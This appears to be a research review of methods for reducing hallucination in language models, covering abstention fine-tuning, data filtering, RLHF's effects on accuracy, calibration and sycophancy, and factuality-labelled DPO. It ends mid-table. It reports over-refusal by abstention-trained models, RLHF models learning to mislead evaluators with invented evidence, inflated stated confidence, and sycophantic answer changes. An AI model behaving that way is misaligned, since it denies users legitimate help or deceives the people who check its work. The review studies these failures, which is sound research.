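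Errors fell by at least two thirds on every set, and correct answers fell by more than a third. On the trained ParaRel subjects, the model lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided, so a score that subtracts one point per error would show no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The trade-off was much better on the new ParaRel subjects, where errors fell by 51 percentage points and correct answers fell by 19.

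Part of the loss probably comes from how the method labels its questions. LLaMA-13B correctly answered 41.5% of the questions on the trained ParaRel subjects before any fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. No test question appeared in the training data, so much of that gain may come from learning what kind of answer to give. R-Tuning-R bases its labels on the model's failures before fine-tuning, so it may teach the model to decline many questions that it could have answered after a little training on the format.

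Cheng and colleagues measured over-refusal directly. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 11,313 others. The trained model answered only 6.0% of them incorrectly, but it answered just 28.6% correctly, compared with 37.4% for the original model when prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. The original model had answered 45% of the questions correctly in all ten attempts, and the trained model declined 43% of these questions that the original could answer reliably.

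The drawback was smaller when Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b-chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. They report a prudence score, which is the share the model declines of the questions it couldn't answer correctly either before or after training. Their over-conservativeness score is the share it declines of the questions it answered correctly before training.

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
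|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| True answers to every question | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| None, but a prompt allows abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| One right answer in ten counts as known | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same rule, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten attempts used | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The accuracy column slightly overstates performance, because it also counts responses that express ignorance but still give the right answer. Even so, the trade-off is better than in the other two trials. Training also barely reduced the model's helpfulness on other requests, such as summaries and creative writing, where GPT-4's ratings fell by at most 0.06 on a ten-point scale.

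The labeling rule probably explains some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues tried every threshold from one right answer in ten to all ten, and found that stricter thresholds produced more abstentions and fewer correct answers. They also trained one model on data labeled at all of these thresholds, with the desired level of caution stated in each prompt, so a developer can adjust the caution to the stakes without retraining.

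### Unfamiliar kinds of question

The habit of declining generalizes very well to unfamiliar questions, although the survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* predicted that it would generalize poorly. One test asks questions about things that don't exist, such as how long a Leogoteo typically lives in the wild. LLaMA-13B declined 98% of these questions after R-Tuning, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the test has no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

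Yang and colleagues ran a fairer check with two sets of 1,000 questions. One set asked about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have known about. The other contained questions that the model had generated and could answer. The version that states its confidence in words declined 80% of the unknown questions and 4% of the known ones, which is impressive for a model trained only on trivia. The simplest version declined 34% of the unknown questions, barely more than the 29% declined with the prompt alone. Questions about recent papers also look different from questions about capitals and composers, so a model could decline them because of their style.

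Abstaining correctly is harder when the known and unknown questions look alike. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Their main measure, the truthful rate, adds correct answers to abstentions on questions that the original model got wrong at least once in ten attempts. It rose from 61.5% with the prompt to 69.9% after fine-tuning. But 75.4% of the questions counted as unknown by that standard, so a model that said "I don't know" to everything would have scored 75.4%, higher than any model in the study.

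*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) repeated R-Tuning with newer models and evaluated them with a reliability score. Questions count as known if the original model answered them correctly and unknown if it didn't, a division that *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) also uses. An answer score combines the share of known questions that the trained model gets right with the share of its answers that are right. An abstention score combines the share of unknown questions it declines with the share of its abstentions that fall on unknown questions. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of these two scores, so a model that always declines scores zero.

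The study that introduced GeoDe, a method that discards ambiguous training questions, trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA only. The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning and a prompt that allows abstention.

| Test set | Llama: prompt | Llama: R-Tuning | Llama: GeoDe | Qwen: prompt | Qwen: R-Tuning | Qwen: GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
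| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

R-Tuning produced large gains on TriviaQA but almost none on the other sets, except on SciQ with Llama, which hardly ever declined a science question when only prompted. On Natural Questions, training raised Llama's abstention score from 56.3 to 78.1 and lowered its answer score from 61.4 to 47.0, so the model became more cautious but not more reliable. GeoDe did better, but with Qwen it beat prompting by only about two points on each of the unfamiliar sets.

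These results give some support to *KARL* (2026), which argues that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorize patterns of refusal and so refuse too often on unfamiliar subjects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly between subjects and that further fine-tuning can erode it. Memorization can't fully explain these results, because one of Yang and colleagues' models separated known questions from unknown ones well. But the survey was mostly right about the questions people actually type into a search engine.

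### Training only on what the model knows

The other method changes the training data but still has the model answer questions. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present NOVA, a data filter. They report gains of 8.6 points on FActScore and 5.1 on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, which match the figures Lamba and colleagues list for this kind of training. The survey classifies the method as "data augmentation", although NOVA removes 95% of the data.

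NOVA estimates how familiar each training example is to the base model. The model first writes several responses to the instruction. One measure, $F_{ins}$, is the spread of these responses in the model's internal representations, which is large if they differ in meaning. The other, $F_{res}$, comes from grouping the responses by meaning, finding the group that best matches the training answer, and taking that group's share of all the responses. The familiarity score is

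$$F_{familiarity} = \frac{F_{res}}{F_{ins}},$$

so it is high when the model responds consistently and agrees with the training answer. NOVA then averages each example's rank on familiarity with its rank on quality, as judged by a reward model trained on expert ratings.

Si and colleagues applied this to a version of the Alpaca instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on the top 5%, about 2,600 examples, and compared it with the same model trained on all 52,000. Training on the smaller set raised FActScore on biographies from 41.9% to 50.5% and the average LongFact score from 82.6 to 87.7. The survey's figures are the best of six combinations of dataset and cutoff. In the other five, FActScore rose by 3.5 to 7.9 points.

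Both models responded to every biography prompt, so abstention did not contribute to the gain, and the trial provides no evidence about over-refusal. The biographies were also slightly longer after filtering, averaging 33.8 facts instead of 32.0. Multiplying these averages by the scores gives roughly 13 supported and 19 unsupported facts per biography before filtering, and 17 of each afterward. Most of the 8.6-point gain therefore came from additional correct facts, while the number of errors fell by only about a tenth.

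The improvement does seem to come from familiarity, since choosing examples by quality alone gave a FActScore of only 43.7%. Choosing by familiarity alone gave 55.6%, the best result of all, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, then fell from 64.6 to 48.6. A developer who filters only for what the model knows may end up with easy examples that teach it little about being useful. NOVA also made answers based on supplied documents about 7 points more faithful and raised FActScore from 53.7% to 60.9% on the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

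Discarding a whole example because of one unfamiliar fact is wasteful. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compare methods that edit the answers instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers, changing only the answers:

- FLAME replaces the human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own.
- UNITcut removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.
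- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answers and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite tests whether the base model can recall each claim in the human answer.

In Recall Rewrite, a larger model edits the answers. If an answer about Afonso II names his mother, for example, the larger model writes five differently worded questions about who she was, and the base model answers each twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a right answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. Otherwise the larger model rewrites the answer without the claim, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

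Each trained model then described 500 varied subjects from a test called WildHalu and wrote biographies of 500 people. The table gives the numbers of claims that a checking model classified as supported and unsupported. The unsupported numbers are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training answers | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: unsupported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported | Biographies: unsupported | Biographies: refusals |
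|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,059 | 2,460 | 2 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 7,882 | 2,920 | 6 | 5,066 | 9,830 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 8,111 | 1,880 | 0 | 5,043 | 6,140 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 1,950 | 1 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 1,160 | 55 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

Becker and colleagues recommend Recall Rewrite, which raised the biography FActScore from 34.1% to 76.4%. But their version of the score counts a refusal as fully supported, and the model refused half the prompts. Without the refusals, its score would be about 52%. The model made 78% fewer unsupported claims than the one trained on the original answers, but also 49% fewer supported claims.

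UNITcut looks like the better choice for many purposes. It removed about a third of the unsupported claims from the biographies and a quarter from the WildHalu descriptions, with practically no loss of supported claims and no rise in refusals. This is the clearest case in these trials of reducing errors with almost no downside, although more than half of the claims in its biographies were still unsupported.

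Becker and colleagues also tested for over-refusal on a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. On altered Natural Questions, in which made-up words replace some nouns, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 51% to 79%. It also raised the share of answerable questions declined from roughly 24% to 47%, as calculated from the published precision. False refusals roughly doubled on the other two parts of the benchmark too. The model also refused some tasks that need few facts. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

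Their most informative experiment varied the share of known claims in the training answers but kept the prompts the same, including 302 that received a refusal. The share of supported claims in the biographies was 52% when all the factual claims in training were known, 40% when half were, and 39% when none were. Refusals fell from 214 to 13 to 4, although each model had trained on the same number of refusals. Examples of refusal therefore seem to have little effect when the other training answers contain unknown claims. The result also suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little, though Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one model, and the answers with more known claims were also longer.

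Recall Rewrite gave similar but smaller gains on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from another developer. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B refused to write 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as that model. The comparison isn't controlled, because Alibaba's version had far more extensive training, but it shows that a model of this size can refuse often without losing so much correct information.

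### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

Both kinds of training work only if something in the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Without that difference, a model could only learn to abstain at random.

An and colleagues looked for the signal in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. They took the state $x$ at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything, and trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be right:

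$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w^\top x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and the probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The questions for which the probe gives exactly 50% form a boundary, and the signed distance from it is

$$d = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Known and unknown questions separate cleanly far from this boundary but overlap heavily near it, in what An and colleagues call the gray zone. Questions in this zone can have misleading labels because the model guessed correctly by luck or gave a right answer in an unexpected format. GeoDe keeps only the 25% of training questions farthest from the boundary and uses the probe's prediction to decide which of them get "I don't know".

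The comparison with simpler methods suggests that the probe is useful mainly for discarding questions. When An and colleagues used its predictions to label questions without discarding any, reliability on TriviaQA was 75.7 for Llama and 73.3 for Qwen, slightly better than R-Tuning for one model and slightly worse for the other. Discarding the gray zone raised both scores above 77. Reading the hidden state after the model answered was no better overall than reading it beforehand, which means that much of the usable signal is present by the end of the question.

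Inconsistent answers are another signal, and one that doesn't require access to a model's internals. A variant of R-Tuning measures the entropy of ten sampled answers,

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. Three answers of Paris and seven of Lyon give 0.61, and ten identical answers give 0. The variant marks the half of the training questions with the highest entropy as unsure, without checking whether any answer is right. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the resulting model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones better than standard R-Tuning did. The method has an obvious blind spot, though, because a model that says Lyon all ten times also gets an entropy of 0.

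NOVA's results suggest that internal states add only a little information beyond the written answers. FActScore fell from 50.5% to 49.8% when Si and colleagues measured the spread of responses with a separate text-embedding model instead of LLaMA's internal states, and to 47.9% when they used a crude count of overlapping words.

It is less clear whether these signals reflect what a particular model has stored or only how hard a question is for any model. Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 their training questions and found that its answers usually varied more on those the smaller LLaMA models had got wrong. On ParaRel, the entropy of its answers was 0.74 for questions that LLaMA-13B got wrong and 0.44 for those it got right. A model could therefore learn to decline questions about obscure people in general, which would look like self-knowledge on most tests and would explain some of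 the over-refusal.

There is some evidence that models learn more than this. Llama-2-7b-chat's share of correct answers fell from 28.6% to 18.4% when Cheng and colleagues trained it on labels from another model, Mistral-7B, and to 8.9% with labels from a third, Baichuan2-7B. This supports the survey's objection to "I don't know" examples that don't reflect the model's own gaps in knowledge. But the borrowed datasets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which would make any model decline to answer more often, so the experiment isn't conclusive.

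A model may also fail a question because it can't retrieve a fact it has stored. Becker and colleagues cite *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), in which Calderon and colleagues found that models' factual accuracy is limited mainly by failures to recall facts rather than failures to store them. If so, many "I don't know" labels are attached to facts the model has stored. Declining is still better than giving a wrong answer, but training on such labels could teach a model to decline when rewording the question or reasoning about it would have retrieved the fact. Testing each fact with several differently worded questions, as Recall Rewrite does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

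The gray zone probably sets the practical limit for abstention training. A model can learn to answer questions when its internal state clearly indicates that it knows the answer, and to decline when its state clearly indicates that it doesn't. In between, any rule gives up some correct answers to avoid errors, and the developer can only choose how many to give up for each error avoided. Consistent mistakes are even harder to prevent, because a model that has firmly learned that Le Bas died in Lyon may show no sign of doubt that training could use.

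## What training on human ratings does to accuracy and confidence

Training a model to abstain requires checking which of its answers are right. Ordinary RLHF skips that step, so an error lowers a response's rating only if a rater notices it.

The surveys disagree about whether training on human ratings (RLHF) causes or reduces hallucination, partly because it affects three things that need not change together: how many false statements the model makes, how well its confidence matches its accuracy (calibration), and how much people approve of its answers. Approval rises fairly reliably, and calibration usually gets worse. False statements became rarer in some trials and more common in others, and the difference seems to depend largely on whether raters could recognize the errors.

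### How raters' mistakes reach the model

Suppose two responses say who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was. One correctly names Dulce of Barcelona in a single line. The other wrongly names Queen Urraca of Castile and adds a confident paragraph about the Castilian court. A rater who knows nothing about medieval Portugal may well prefer the second.

The reward model gives each response a score $r$. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices using

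$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer the paragraph about Urraca, its score ends up $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, above the score of the correct answer. The language model then learns to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a penalty of this kind, with a strength of $\beta$. If training fully succeeds, the probability of a response $y$ becomes proportional to

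$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)$ is its probability under the SFT model. If the SFT model was equally likely to write either response, the odds in favor of the false one are now $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With a $\beta$ of 1, the model picks the false response 60% of the time, the same as the raters. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it picks it 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can become a near-certain habit.

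Raters who choose at random do less harm, because their choices leave the two scores equal. Such choices may be common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters in the PRISM dataset gave identical content scores across the whole scale, which suggests that people may have no real preference about routine factual answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that standard RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference. This is reasonable for random choices, but it does not correct for a preference for detail or confidence that most raters share.

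AI judges' scores can also depend little on factual accuracy. In an example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, correcting a factual error in a response raised an AI judge's score by only 0.1.

Raters may also notice an error and decide it doesn't matter much. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labeling training data, and reversed that order for the final evaluation.

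### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

For the questions, they used two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two models, and the other on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, they imitated hasty checking by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of 34 on average.

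Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions from each task, without telling them which model had written each one. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after RLHF |
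|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the later version's errors were more persuasive on the same questions.

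The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was often irrelevant, or the model began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. In one case it supported its answer with made-up quotations full of dollar figures, and the evaluator mentioned the statistics as a reason to agree. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58%, but its error was easier to find.

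As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which hardly anyone can read carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors. Real ratings are often hasty too, so the experiment is still a reasonable warning about answers that take more time to check than raters will give them.

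### False statements before and after RLHF

The best-known evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked the model's responses for RLHF. To measure hallucination, contractors checked for faithfulness errors, marking whether responses to tasks such as summarizing a supplied text contained information that wasn't in the text. Ouyang and colleagues report a rate of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

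That comparison combines the effects of two kinds of training. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, has a table that also includes the version with only supervised fine-tuning. The table's figure for InstructGPT is somewhat lower than the paper's.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with hallucinations (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
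| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced all of the fall in hallucination on these tasks, and RLHF then more than doubled the rate. Raters still preferred InstructGPT, the RLHF model, to the largest SFT model 73% of the time on OpenAI's customer prompts, most of which were other kinds of tasks.

Part of the increase could come from longer responses. Contractors gave each response a single yes or no for hallucination, so a longer response had more chances to fail. Half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, and a model that imitates them will tend to be brief. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected the SFT model of giving very short or degenerate responses. Scoring the responses claim by claim would show whether RLHF increased the share of claims that were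 hallucinated or only made the responses longer.

By contrast, RLHF doubled the score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, while supervised fine-tuning didn't help. The smallest InstructGPT model was an exception, scoring slightly below a GPT-3 model of the same size. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models were also better than GPT-3 at giving an uninformative answer instead of a confident falsehood.

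GPT-4 shows a similar gain. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but its score improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement may be memorization.

Still, a gain on TruthfulQA is plausible, because many raters can recognize a popular myth. But ratings can't supply facts that the rater doesn't know and the model hasn't learned. GPT-4's base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, which suggests that RLHF added little knowledge. GPT-4 also missed a TruthfulQA question about the surname of a rock guitarist named Elvis, the son of an actor. It chose Presley instead of Perkins.

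InstructGPT also gave answers based on some false premises that any rater would recognize. When it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its output was that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few questions of this kind, which would have given raters few chances to correct such answers.

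More recent evidence is mixed. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used standard DPO to further train seven open models that already followed instructions. The preference data came from both people and AI judges. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for factuality from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination.

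| Model | Hallucination rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |

The rate rose in five models and fell in two, and the average across all seven barely changed, from 22.0% to 22.1%. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the increases to preferences that reward fluency and confidence regardless of truth. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the two models with the highest initial rates improved. Perhaps those models made more of the obvious errors that judges do penalize. Chaduvula and colleagues didn't sort the errors by how easy they were to spot, so their results can't show whether this is true.

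### Calibration and stated confidence

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model on MMLU questions is the standard evidence that post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, damages calibration. The base model was well calibrated and GPT-4 was less so, although the two scored about the same on exams. Post-training had apparently preserved the model's knowledge but made its probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

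The formula for RLHF shows how this can happen. Suppose the SFT model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and that on questions like this A is right 60% of the time. If A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds in favor of A by $e^{2}$, which raises its probability to 92% even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

OpenAI's comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates preference training from supervised fine-tuning in one family of models, though it uses DPO instead of RLHF. It compares the base model Mistral-7B with a fine-tuned version and a version that was fine-tuned and then trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the DPO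 loss, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities as the usual next-token loss does.

Post-training doesn't always leave a model badly calibrated, as o1-preview's results on SimpleQA showed. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 assigned its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. This compares two models rather than stages of training, but it shows how widely calibration can vary.

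Developers can also correct some overconfidence after training. If answers with a stated probability of 92% are right 60% of the time, a program can change the stated probability to 60%.

The confidence a model states in words is a separate problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models pairs of identical responses, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. Every reward model tested favored the high-confidence version, some more strongly than others. A model trained on such a reward can therefore raise its reward by stating a higher confidence score, without improving its answer. The study also found that, after RLHF, models overstated their confidence on a range of tests, including grade-school mathematics and science questions.

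The chat format may add to this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

RLHF can also make a model too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened partly because they told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. Instructions to raters can therefore influence how confident a model sounds, but rewarding either hedging or confidence across the board does not make the model more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

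### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can lead a model to make false statements that match a rater's beliefs. In an example from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but apologized and changed its answer to India when the user expressed doubt. The model evidently had the right answer available, so this type of error has little to do with missing knowledge.

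Sharma and colleagues found similar behavior in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

To find out whether human preferences encourage this, they analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labeled each pair of responses on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of that choice. But no single feature changed the chance that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

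In a second test, Sharma and colleagues prepared three responses to each of 266 misconceptions: a persuasive response that agreed with the user, a brief correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above the brief correction 95% of the time. The agreeable response's detail probably contributed to that figure as much as its agreement did, because the reward model usually scored the explained correction higher still. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it scored the agreeable response above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

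These preferences had mixed effects when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to improve responses. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses reduced some forms of sycophancy. But when a model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions, the response that the reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful responses would have cut this to about 25%.

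Later papers often blame preference learning for sycophancy based on such results, although *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the claim more directly on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In one of their three tests, which is about facts, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, and another model then disputes the answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

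| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference learning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference learning reduced this behavior in two models and increased it slightly in the third. The other tests measured agreement with the user's opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Preference learning increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. The largest increase from any stage after supervised fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

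This is good evidence that preference learning doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic, and that much of the sycophancy can exist before preference learning starts. It is weaker evidence about the systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, because the three open models are small and learned from preferences through DPO or a similar method, without the separate reward model that RLHF uses.

The preference data also look less one-sided than the earlier results implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including the one from Anthropic, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Rewarding agreement with a true statement doesn't teach a model to make false ones, though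 a reward model may not learn to distinguish it from agreement with a false statement.

To trace sycophancy to particular training data, Yang, Zehr and colleagues looked for an internal pattern in each model that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model more or less sycophantic. In every model, the four datasets that activated this pattern most strongly were all for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the sycophancy. Human ratings could also have influenced the models indirectly, because developers often use existing chatbots' answers as demonstrations. If those chatbots had learned to flatter from human ratings, a new model could learn to flatter by imitating them, before being trained on any preference data.

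## Trials of preference learning with factual labels

For preference learning, developers can check which of two answers has fewer errors and label that one as preferred, instead of relying on what raters like. The rest of the method stays the same. Most trials of this idea use DPO. Several report that errors fell by half or more, but in one of them most of the reduction disappeared when a different judge counted the errors, and some of the models also stated fewer correct facts.

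### What DPO learns from a pair of answers

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO computes

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \text{penalty} = -\log \sigma(\beta m).$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO. Each fraction is how many times more likely an answer has become since DPO began, so $m$ is positive when the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts $\beta m$ to a number between 0 and 1. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move further from the frozen copy to reach the same penalty.

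In an example from Chaduvula and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is just "Canberra", and the other confidently names Sydney and calls it the country's most iconic city. Before training, both fractions are 1, so $m$ is 0 and the penalty is 0.693. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, an update that makes "Canberra" twice as likely and the Sydney answer half as likely would lower the penalty to 0.626 if the label favors Canberra, but raise it to 0.765 if the label favors Sydney. Training would continue in this direction under the first label and reverse it under the second, because the label is the only part of the formula that indicates which answer is true.

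*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, shows that updates are larger for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. But the penalty depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the right answer becomes less likely. If "Canberra" became half as likely and the Sydney answer a tenth as likely, the penalty would be 0.616, lower than in the example where "Canberra" became more likely. The probability lost by both answers could go to another wrong answer, such as Melbourne.

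### Labels from Wikipedia or from the model's own confidence

The first clear demonstration came from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They used Llama-1 7B to write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions, such as the symptoms of a stroke. They scored every answer, paired it with every other answer to the same prompt, and labeled the one with the higher score as preferred. They tried two ways of scoring:

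- **Wikipedia:** The score is the answer's FActScore, with language models doing the checking.
- **Confidence:** GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. Llama answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

The confidence method needs no reference text, but as Tian and colleagues describe it, the score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether its answers agree with the claim. A biography that calls Ma a flutist could therefore score well on that claim if the model nearly always answered "cello".

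They tested the trained models by asking about 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own SFT and RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
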